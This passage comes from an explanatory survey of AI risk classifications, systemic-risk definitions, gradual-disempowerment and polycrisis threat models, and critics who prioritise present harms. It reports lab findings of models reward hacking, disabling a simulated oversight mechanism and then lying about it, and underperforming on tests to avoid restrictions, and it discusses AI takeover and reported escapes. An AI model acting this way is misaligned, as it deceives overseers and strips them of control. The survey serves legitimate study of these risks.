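Uuk and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their work. Most important, they did not evaluate whether any of the risks was plausible. They based the taxonomy on a rapid first reading and were still coding the papers more thoroughly. A significant portion of the papers had not been peer reviewed. They chose keywords from a brief, unstructured look at the literature, and the screening involved judgment. For example, one of the 26 documents they dropped at the last stage was "When Brain Computer Interfaces Pose an Existential Risk", which they judged not to discuss large-scale risks.

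A risk's inclusion on the list shows only that scholars have written about it. The number of categories means little too, because another team could have read the same papers and merged democracy with information, or split the economy into jobs, inequality and finance. The count therefore doesn't show that irreversible change, one of the thirteen categories, makes up a thirteenth of the problem.

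The promised fuller version of *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* does not seem to have appeared. The paper's online record lists only one submission, dated November 24, 2024. In an undated talk, *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk still presented the same 86 papers, 13 categories and 50 sources as early findings. Hacker and colleagues still cited the 2024 version in 2026.

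### The International AI Safety Report 2026

A much larger group of experts published a shorter list in a February 2026 report. The report is part of a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated an adviser, and over 100 experts contributed. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. Three of them (Carina Prunkl, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco) had also worked on the 2024 review.

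Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort risks by how the harm comes about.

| Category | How the harm arises | Risks discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI to cause harm | Crime using AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | AI fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways | Unreliable output, loss of control |
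| Systemic risks | AI spreads widely through society and the economy | Effects on the labor market, risks to human autonomy |

They say these categories may overlap and may not cover every risk. They warn that including a risk doesn't necessarily mean that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for action.

Malfunctions vary widely in severity. Bengio and colleagues discuss unreliable output, which includes invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They then discuss loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think it implausible because they believe AI will never develop the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

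The two can reasonably be discussed together because in both a system does something nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that scores well on a test without doing the intended task. This makes the model less reliable and can also hide a dangerous ability from its testers. In one laboratory study, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored worse than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

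Bengio and colleagues do not treat these incidents as small losses of control, however. An unreliable chatbot can do harm just by giving a wrong answer, but the severe scenarios would require a system to combine several advanced abilities over a long period in the real world and use them to undermine oversight. From evidence published before December 2025, they concluded that existing systems could not yet do this. For such a scenario to happen, they say, AI must have the necessary abilities and tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity.

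Bengio and colleagues also divide loss of control between two categories. Their malfunction category covers the *active* form, in which AI systems undermine human control. In the *passive* form, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they lose control without any system resisting them. The classification places similar scenarios under human autonomy, which it treats as a systemic risk. Sorting by mechanism therefore separates the two forms, even though either loss of control might be permanent.

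Short summaries can omit the extreme cases. In *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources illustrates the three categories with cyberattacks, misleading information and labor market risks. These examples don't indicate that one of the categories includes a possible route to extinction.

### Why put everything together?

One reason for a single list is that someone who looked only for deaths, or only for threats to humanity's survival, could miss other harms to society. Uuk and colleagues point out that AI can harm a society without directly harming any particular person in it. For example, fake content online can lower general trust, and subtle manipulation of political messages could change the result of an election without violating anyone's individual rights.

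A broad list can also help people whose main concern is extinction. Uuk and colleagues suggest that connections between risks could make them more likely and more severe. For example, competition between countries could lead developers to neglect safety, which might make a loss of control more likely. An analyst who studied only the loss of control would overlook a chance to intervene earlier.

But every list leaves something out, so even an unranked one depends on an earlier decision about which risks to include. The 2026 safety report is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Discrimination, for example, has its own entry in the 2024 review but no section in the 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues chose to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is thinnest and policymakers find it hardest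 to know when to act. They left the broader concerns to other bodies, including a UN scientific panel whose preliminary report came out on July 1, 2026, according to the references in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

Another reason for a single list is neutrality. People who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction can still agree that scholars have raised the possibility. This makes it easier for them to write a document together, and for governments with different priorities to endorse the process. The negotiators of the EU's code of practice found agreement harder because they were deciding what companies would have to do.

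Uuk and colleagues hope that their taxonomy will help policymakers set priorities, but it contains no estimates of likelihood or severity, the two components of risk in the AI Act's definition. Policymakers with limited budgets would have to find these estimates elsewhere. Not everyone will accept that an unranked list is neutral. To someone persuaded by Parfit, it makes the end of humanity look like one problem among many. A skeptic could complain that a speculative danger gains credibility from appearing beside well-documented ones.

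Lists can also give lawmakers and companies a common vocabulary. The AI Act required guidance for providers of general-purpose models by May 2025 and envisaged a taxonomy of systemic risks, and Uuk and colleagues offered theirs as groundwork. Uuk also helped write a far larger catalog, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI risk repository*. So far the vocabulary is only partly shared. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that arise as AI spreads through society, which excludes cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Act counts both as systemic risks, a difference that Bengio and colleagues point out in a footnote.

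### Are systemic harms mostly gradual?

Uuk and colleagues write that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and "tend to be cumulative rather than sudden events", and they compare these risks to climate change. If they are right, a regulator who waited for one dramatic failure might miss most of the harm.

The claim is plausible for several of the 13 categories, including democracy, discrimination and the environment, but it fits warfare and some of the control scenarios less well. It is also a claim about the world, whereas the review only describes what scholars have written, and Uuk and colleagues give no count of how many papers describe gradual harms. Even a count would partly reflect the choice of search terms, since people tend to use "structural harm" and "societal impact" for slow changes.

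*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) counts both sudden harm and slow erosion as systemic. The paper studies what could happen when many AI agents, programs that act with some independence, affect one another. An error in a power grid run by such agents could cause a sudden, widespread blackout. Bank runs can also take only days. The paper's example of slow erosion is social media, where ranking algorithms and people's changing opinions have interacted to increase polarization.

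### Has "systemic" lost its meaning?

The word "systemic" may no longer mean much if it covers a blackout, a biased hiring tool, a polluted river and a rogue AI. Carey calls it a catch-all and argues that, in the AI Act, it mainly stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose AI will do. He writes that the risks from general-purpose models, unlike the well-documented failures of finance, are speculative and diffuse, and that many arise from how a model interacts with society.

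The vague definition of systemic risk has legal consequences. The AI Act sorts other AI systems into tiers, but it classifies general-purpose models by whether they pose systemic risk, and places extra duties on those that do. Carey argues that lawmakers have left much of the definition to the companies that build the models. He considers regulation essential, but thinks this approach gives the appearance of regulation without settling whether the danger exists or how large it is. Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the GPAI Code of Practice*, similarly asks whether companies will exploit the ambiguity.

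More research alone may not settle what systemic risk means. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on what those three call a convergence problem. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each model systemic risk legitimately and still reach incompatible accounts, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them.

The term had also spread beyond banking long before the AI Act. Carey notes that the OECD applied it in 2003 to dangers that threaten health, transport, telecommunications and the environment. Hacker and colleagues try to recover what such uses have in common. They collected definitions from finance, nuclear safety, climate research and the study of complex systems, and drew out four dimensions:

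- **Scale and scope.** The harm affects a large part of a system.
- **Collective harm.** The damage can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals, as when an institution stops working.
- **Potential irreversibility.** The harm may last a long time or be impossible to undo.
- **Complexity.** Connections between the parts let failures cascade in ways that people cannot fully predict.

Hacker and colleagues then describe four levels at which such a risk can arise. It can come from a single model that many organizations use, or from several models that fail together, as when trading systems with similar training all react to a shock in the same way. It can also come from the combination of a model and a platform, as when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. Finally, it can arise when an institution builds AI into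 its decisions, as when police forces decide where to send officers using predictions that reproduce old biases.

This framework excludes some harms, such as a chatbot getting someone's birthday wrong, because the error stays local. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man to child murder, and Hacker and colleagues say that even a harm this serious may not be systemic if such cases remain exceptional. False output becomes systemic when there is enough of it to damage trust in information generally, including evidence in court. The term "systemic" therefore still distinguishes some harms from others, which answers part of Carey's objection. But Hacker and colleagues apply the four dimensions by judgment, without numerical thresholds, and conclude that all three of their main test cases (large-scale discrimination, false output and environmental damage) qualify. A company would still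 often have to guess in advance whether its product posed a systemic risk.

The test cases also use "irreversible" in different senses, and only the environmental case involves clearly permanent harm. For discrimination, Hacker and colleagues mean that an apology or a model update cannot undo the effects of exclusion. For false output, they say that the cumulative damage to information is difficult to reverse. For the environment, they point to carbon that stays in the atmosphere for centuries and to tipping points that bring permanent change.

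Irreversibility may not be part of the older concept of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues reprint seven definitions of systemic risk in an appendix, and none mentions irreversibility. The closest, from climate research, refers to how long a risk lasts. A definition from nuclear safety mentions the release of radioactivity, which can contaminate land for decades, but only to compare a market crash to a nuclear accident. Three of the seven explicitly mention cascading failure. The older definitions therefore give a good reason to ask how far a harm from AI could spread, but little guidance on whether a society could recover from it.

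## The view that recoverable harms can add up to permanent loss

Since 2024, several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that harms a society could survive one at a time might together cause an existential catastrophe, without a rogue superintelligence and perhaps without any single disaster. They still consider such a permanent loss worse than harm people recover from. Their accounts differ most in how they explain why nobody could undo the damage.

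### Decisive and accumulative pathways

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh later helped write the 2024 review that describes systemic harms as mostly cumulative, and her own paper applies a similar idea to the worst outcomes.

On the decisive pathway, one abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or its prospects. The standard illustration is Bostrom's story of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain useful material. Every computer it seizes makes it better at seizing more, and harder to stop. Kasirzadeh argues that nothing would hold the system back in the way that a shortage of prey reduces the number of predators in nature.

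The accumulative pathway has many causes, none of them existential alone. It runs in five steps:

1. Different AI systems do damage in different places, for instance to elections, labor markets and computer security.
2. The harms interact and wear down society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and correct itself.
3. Some event puts the weakened society under sudden stress.
4. Failures spread from one system to the next, as when an overloaded power station shuts down and overloads its neighbors.
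5. Society collapses and never recovers.

Kasirzadeh compares the early steps to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate. She allows for partial recoveries, but in her account the overall trend is toward fragility.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh describes an imaginary world in 2040 to show how the steps might fit together. She calls it "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters in MISTER stand for the harms that have built up by then.

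- Manipulation: AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as people respond. Fakes are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: Criminals take over household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use them to attack power grids. Small private labs use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell whether a message from someone they trust is genuine.
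- Surveillance and erosion of trust: Democracies have adopted the methods of authoritarian states, and people change their behavior because someone might be watching.
- Economic destabilization: Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centered one.
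- Rights infringement: Constant data collection has made breaches of privacy routine, and AI systems single people out for discriminatory scrutiny.

In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets crash. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Small faults in AI systems become serious in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

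The story shows how one harm can worsen another. Distrust of officials may do limited damage in an ordinary year, but during a blackout it could stop people from following life-saving instructions. Some of the details fit the theory less well. Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could make systems collapse once they are fragile enough, but the simultaneous blackouts on three continents in the story would be a disaster even in a stable world. The new pathogens, perhaps the deadliest item on the list, play no part in the ending. The scenario ends with wars, disorder and the "potential for irreversible collapse", so it illustrates the first four steps much better than the fifth.

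### The polycrisis model

The philosopher Adam Bales developed a similar idea with more attention to the separate claims it involves. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the possibility of a catastrophic one into three claims:

- AI will cause several harms that it makes sense to consider separately, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
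- The harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would have done in isolation.
- The total will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

For two harms, A and B, the claim about interaction is that

harm(A and B together) is much greater than harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

Bales believes this mainly because some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. He describes four ways this could happen. Unemployment and inequality could create a large group of people who want elite status, cannot get it and try to overthrow the existing elite, which would weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would give them less reason to fix problems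 that only they have the power to fix. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A similar attack during a pandemic, when hospitals had no empty beds for diverted patients, would probably do far more harm than one in a quiet month.

Bales asks whether things could still go terribly wrong under three assumptions that rule out the usual story of a sudden takeover. Power stays spread among many people, companies and governments, so no one can defy the rest of the world with impunity. Change speeds up, but people can still engage with it. AI agents become common, but none pursues a goal without limit the way the paperclip maker does. Bales does not argue for these assumptions.

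Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He compares his work to that of NASA planners, who study how a mission might fail without having to prove that it will. He deliberately leaves out good news, such as the chance that AI will help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. He also accepts that interactions can reduce harm, since a few dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. Because he sets aside much of what would make catastrophe unlikely, the model gives no reason to think that a polycrisis is *likely* to end in one.

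### Disempowerment without a disaster

In both accounts so far, society becomes less and less able to function. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to permanent loss in which the economy and the state might work better than ever, but without benefiting people.

One argument for this view starts from the observation that large institutions serve human interests partly because they cannot run without humans. People influence these institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but much of their influence is implicit. A government that needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if its leaders care nothing for them. Employers who cannot easily replace their staff have a similar reason to treat them tolerably.

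AI could remove these reasons one by one. A company replaces some employees with cheaper AI, and its competitors have to do the same. As wages shrink, businesses have less to gain from selling to ordinary people. The government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of workers. AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and take over more of the work of officials and police. No one has to intend the result, and many of the changes would look like improvements when people made them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the changes would also reinforce one another, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which then shape the economy.

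They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered have less influence than AI systems but may still live comfortably. People who are absolutely disempowered can no longer secure even what they need. A comfortable but powerless humanity would not meet the U.S. Code's definition of an existential outcome, which requires extinction. It could meet Ord's, because people would have lost the ability to decide their own future.

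According to *Gradual disempowerment*, an article by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, humanity could lose power in this way even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against people. Making each system obey its owner would not be enough, because the owners' choices drive the process.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the scenario to three steps: capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and without jobs they cannot afford to survive. It leaves out the most important step, which is whatever stops governments from helping. In a very productive economy, a government could solve mass poverty by taxing the owners of AI and sharing out the money, so the poverty is neither hopeless nor permanent unless something prevents this. Kulveit and colleagues supply that step, arguing that by the time people needed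 the help, they would have lost the means to make a government provide it.

### Hazards, vulnerabilities and risk factors

The idea that slow, unspectacular problems could end in existential catastrophe is older than these papers. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter based on work they presented at a conference in 2016, complained that research on existential risk concentrated on single events that could kill everyone. They proposed a formula that resembles one used in the study of natural disasters:

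existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society that faces it, such as buildings that collapse easily. Exposure is the contact between the two. Weak buildings are a problem only if they stand in an earthquake zone. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a small hazard can create a large risk where the other two are high. Liu and colleagues made an exception for hazards so extreme that no society could withstand them, such as a physics experiment that destroyed Earth's surroundings.

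Liu and colleagues' examples of vulnerability include the lack of an asteroid defense, the world's reliance on a few staple crops, and security flaws in computer chips that nearly everyone uses. Some countries accept a vulnerability on purpose. Keeping nuclear forces ready to launch as soon as sensors indicate an attack may deter enemies better, but a false alarm could then start a war. Liu and colleagues also thought that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda from AI could spread distrust and damage international cooperation, leaving the world less able to handle any existential risk, including those unrelated to AI.

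Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. In the chapter's terms, her first four steps are that accumulating harms raise vulnerability until a hazard that society could once have withstood makes it collapse. The formula has no factor for recovery, however, so it can express why a fragile society would fall further than a robust one but not why it would fail to recover.

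Ord had also made room for ordinary harms in *The Precipice*. He calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. His main example is war between great powers. Such a war would probably not end humanity, but it could lead countries to build worse weapons, take more chances with new technology and stop cooperating. Ord guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain to stay at peace. He put the total at one in six, so the share he attributed to great-power war was

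1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points

That is more than he attributed to many dangers that could kill everyone directly. Someone who thinks existential risk differs in kind from other risks can therefore agree that disinformation or mass unemployment matters for humanity's survival.

A risk factor is an ordinary harm that makes a separate catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, more likely, whereas on the accumulative pathway the ordinary harms and the failures they cause together make up the catastrophe. Bales's paper includes both possibilities. He notes that a society weakened by AI would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

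Kasirzadeh presents Ord as a defender of the decisive view. She quotes him as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", not for a combination of events that is merely bad in sum. But her own definition of the accumulative pathway also includes a triggering event after which recovery is impossible. Someone could call that event the decisive moment and still believe that decades of smaller harms had made it possible. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that Ord elsewhere describes climate change as gradual and contrasts it with the sudden danger of nuclear war. *The Precipice* also discusses dystopias that nobody wants but that people cannot escape because they cannot coordinate, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

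The quotation does conflict with gradual disempowerment, which may have no decisive moment. Suppose humanity's chance of a good future falls from 90% to 10% in 40 steps of two percentage points. No single step destroys humanity's potential, but together the steps remove eight-ninths of the future's expected value. It would be odd to deny that this was an existential catastrophe just because nobody could say when it happened. Greaves tentatively argues that, on the best understanding of "potential", losing potential amounts to losing expected value. If so, humanity can lose its potential gradually.

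### What would make the loss permanent?

Kasirzadeh leaves computer simulations of the accumulative pathway to future work, but a toy model with invented numbers can show what it requires. Let C be a society's capacity to function, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year the society repairs some of its damage:

repair = 0.4 × C × (1 − C/100)

Repair is small when C is near 100, because little is broken, and when C is near 0, because little is left to do the repairing. It peaks at 10 points a year when C is 50. Suppose AI causes a fixed amount of damage every year. Repair and damage then balance at two levels of C. The society settles at the higher level, but if a sudden shock pushes it below the lower one, damage exceeds repair and C keeps falling until it reaches zero.

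| Damage per year | Level where society settles | Point of no return | Largest sudden shock it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Anything short of total destruction |
| 6.4 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 9.6 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| More than 10 | None | None | Collapses without a shock |

This supports much of what Kasirzadeh says. When yearly damage rises from 6.4 to 9.6, the society's condition falls by a quarter, from 80 to 60, but the largest shock it can survive shrinks by two-thirds. A country could appear to be coping while having very little margin left.

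The first row is a problem for her conclusion, though, because the society recovers from any level above zero if the yearly damage stops. In the MISTER scenario, it is not obvious that the damage would continue. Automated trading, mass surveillance and personalized propaganda all need electricity and working networks, which the crisis knocks out. Wars and epidemics might go on doing harm, but they eventually end. The collapse would be permanent only if something kept the damage going or destroyed people's ability to rebuild.

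Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but not that it would be permanent, and the disruption from COVID-19 mostly faded. Her reply would be stronger with the added premise that societies recover from collapse largely with help from neighbors who escaped it, since a global collapse would leave no such neighbors. Her paper does not examine how much past recoveries depended on outside help.

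Bales explains permanence more fully, describing three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. In the first, a few people, companies or countries gain extreme power and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. In the second, competition pushes everyone to hand decisions to AI systems, until those systems run society in the narrow interests of their owners or in pursuit of poor substitutes for human welfare, such as GDP. In the third, AI systems seize power, which is easier because they already hold much of it and because a society in crisis is slow to notice and respond.

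All three routes abandon Bales's starting assumption that many different people and human institutions hold power. Bales says he meant his assumptions to describe only how the story begins. Even so, it follows that the permanence comes from the dictatorship, loss of control or AI takeover that the polycrisis makes more likely, and not from the polycrisis itself. The takeover route is Kasirzadeh's decisive pathway preceded by a long crisis. In Ord's terms, the polycrisis would be a risk factor for takeover. For the other two routes, Bales says only that the outcome would be existential if it persisted.

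Gradual disempowerment is the clearest example of how recoverable harms could become permanent, because people lose the power to reverse them. A strike has no force if AI does the work, and soldiers cannot protect a crowd by refusing to fire if the weapons are automated. A country that decided to put people back in charge might fall behind rivals that did not. The cause also persists, unlike that of a blackout, because the AI systems that displaced people keep the economy running. In the toy model, damage would continue indefinitely and the means of repair would disappear.

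This answer depends on a much stronger assumption about technology, that AI would replace people in nearly every role that gives them leverage, including in the police and the army. If governments still needed even a modest number of willing humans, those humans could bargain. Kulveit and colleagues seem to use "effectively irreversible" to mean that nobody with a reason to undo the change would have the power to do so, which is weaker than saying it could never be undone. For example, a split among the owners of AI might make ordinary people valuable as allies again.

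### Would people let it happen?

Another criticism of these accounts is sociological. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In his reading, all of their feedback loops make matters worse. He thinks they leave out negative feedback, which counteracts change, and especially the kind that comes from people noticing what is happening and organizing against it.

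He gives examples from earlier periods of upheaval. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the Luddites were.

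Jedlička goes further and suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could transform society before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". If enough people come to believe that AI will make them powerless, they may force governments to restrict it, and their belief would then prevent what they feared. In terms of the toy model, the yearly damage would not stay fixed, because people would respond to rising damage by reducing it.

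The objection is fair to the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues as written, but it overstates how passive the people in them are. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it, so resistance speeds up the decline. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička notes, expect automated security forces to prevent a revolution. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether resistance would work. The Luddites are an awkward precedent because they failed to stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also accepts that conflict could strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt broke out.

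If Kulveit and colleagues are right about leverage, a strike by programmers or police officers can succeed while employers still need them, but the same strike ten years later might achieve nothing. Gradual change is dangerous on this account partly because the harms may not become bad enough to provoke a revolt until after the best opportunity to revolt has passed.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries is more relevant to permanence. Kulveit and colleagues write of disempowerment that is global and permanent, but governments are regulating AI in different ways. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's protections for workers could soften the shock of job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy lets it intervene in how AI spreads. Neither arrangement guarantees that ordinary people keep their influence, especially the Chinese one. Still,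 a single large region where people remained in charge could show others an alternative and perhaps help them recover. The loss would be permanent everywhere only if competition eventually removed people from control in every such region. Bales thinks that groups that refused to hand decisions to AI might well lose out to groups that handed them over, but how quickly would depend on how large an advantage AI gives and on whether the groups that refused could defend themselves without it.

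## The view that recoverable and present harms should come first

Some critics of the focus on extinction risk want governments and researchers to start with the harm AI is already doing, for example through biased decisions, deepfakes and disinformation. The journal *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The month before, leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

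Some people who hold this view object to the evidence for existential risk, some to the people who have defined it, and some to the word "recoverable" because it overlooks those who get hurt. People often treat these as a single objection, but someone can accept one and reject the rest. "Present" and "recoverable" also mean different things. The carbon that a data center emits today is a present harm that will last for centuries, whereas AI-driven mass unemployment would be recoverable but is still mostly a forecast.

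### Observed and conjectured harms

A company that suspects its hiring software of bias can count how often the software rejects qualified women, change it and count again. It then knows how common the harm is and whether the remedy works. Nobody can do this for an AI takeover. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), analysts of the most advanced AI cannot list everything that might go wrong, so they have no definite set of events to assign probabilities to. The paper recommends inventing plausible disasters in a structured way and then analyzing them.

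Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that researchers favor speculative risks because they can tell a more complete story about them. They say a field that looks for a single hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They think this is partly why AI often ranks above climate change, for which there is far more data.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from the history of technology, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing methods, building products with them and getting organizations to adopt those products all take time. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right,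 its downsides will probably resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a law that let only a few companies build powerful models might give those companies more power over everyone else without preventing an AI takeover. They recommend making the reduction of uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and relying mainly on resilience to address catastrophic risks. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the argument against drastic measures does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, job losses or environmental damage.

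But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Someone could accept their median forecast and still think there was a 5% chance of permanently losing control of AI, which is the chance that people concerned about existential risk worry about.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, objects more broadly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes that anyone can set apart a category of "speculative risk" and then give it low priority. One reason to agree is that nobody can learn about extinction by trial and error, so waiting for observed cases would rule out precautions altogether, however good the indirect evidence became.

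The *Nature* editorial contrasted existential risks with "actual risks", but harm that AI has already done is only evidence of a risk that it may do the same again. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, suggests the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before they take it seriously. Without a minimum level of evidence, that principle leads to the fanaticism that troubles philosophers. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold, so that highly improbable or fictional dangers do not use up the field's resources. The dispute would then be about whether an AI catastrophe passes the threshold, and evidence about the early steps of such a catastrophe would be relevant.

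Some of the critics now take those steps more seriously. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organization that will study, among other things, whether AI could automate AI research. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on such automation. They say they take the possibility seriously, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

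The title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI company heads in the corner for people who believe in the power and ignore the obstacles. They also place some of the industry's strongest critics there, because these critics see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe. The opposite corner is for people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously. For instance, they accept that clinical trials could delay AI-designed drugs, but they want to ask how to make the trials faster.

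They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that still work when someone misuses a model or a model misbehaves. That reason applies to future catastrophes as much as to current harms, so their call for resilience is not a claim that present harms should come first.

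Part of what was conjectured has also now been observed. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, complains that science-fiction scenarios mainly express fear and do not help anyone find realistic policies. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) discusses a newspaper article in which rogue AIs hack out of their containers and design an unstoppable virus. He calls the hacking plausible and says it is "already happening". Evidence of escapes does not show that AI will go on to design the virus, but critics can no longer treat the whole scenario as conjecture.

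### Whose values define the danger?

Cremer and Kemp's second complaint is about who gets to decide what counts as a catastrophe. They believe a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. It combines the hope that people will become something better than human, the utilitarian belief that the best world has the largest sum of well-being, and the view that concern for the distant future should often determine what people do now. They think few people hold all three positions. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

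These values affect what counts as a disaster. Suppose humanity lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years but makes no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition classes this future as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would find it odd to put the two in the same category.

Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving humanity's "potential" undefined. He wants humanity to make itself safe before holding a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe without some idea of what would count as losing it. Even calling a possible society a dystopia involves a value judgment.

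Values also affect which remedies seem acceptable. Someone who thinks humanity's purpose is to develop technology will see a permanent halt to AI as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp note that *The Precipice* names AI as the largest source of existential risk this century but recommends research on making it safe, rather than delaying it or putting it under democratic control. They also criticize a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers fitting every citizen with a "freedom tag", a set of cameras and microphones that officials would monitor for signs that anyone was building a catastrophic weapon.

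Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify greater powers, as they have done with lesser threats. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the law's provisions underpin much of the country's current surveillance. Nuclear weapons led the country to give the president sole power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions. Emergency powers may not help people survive a disaster, either. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where executives had more such powers, after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster.

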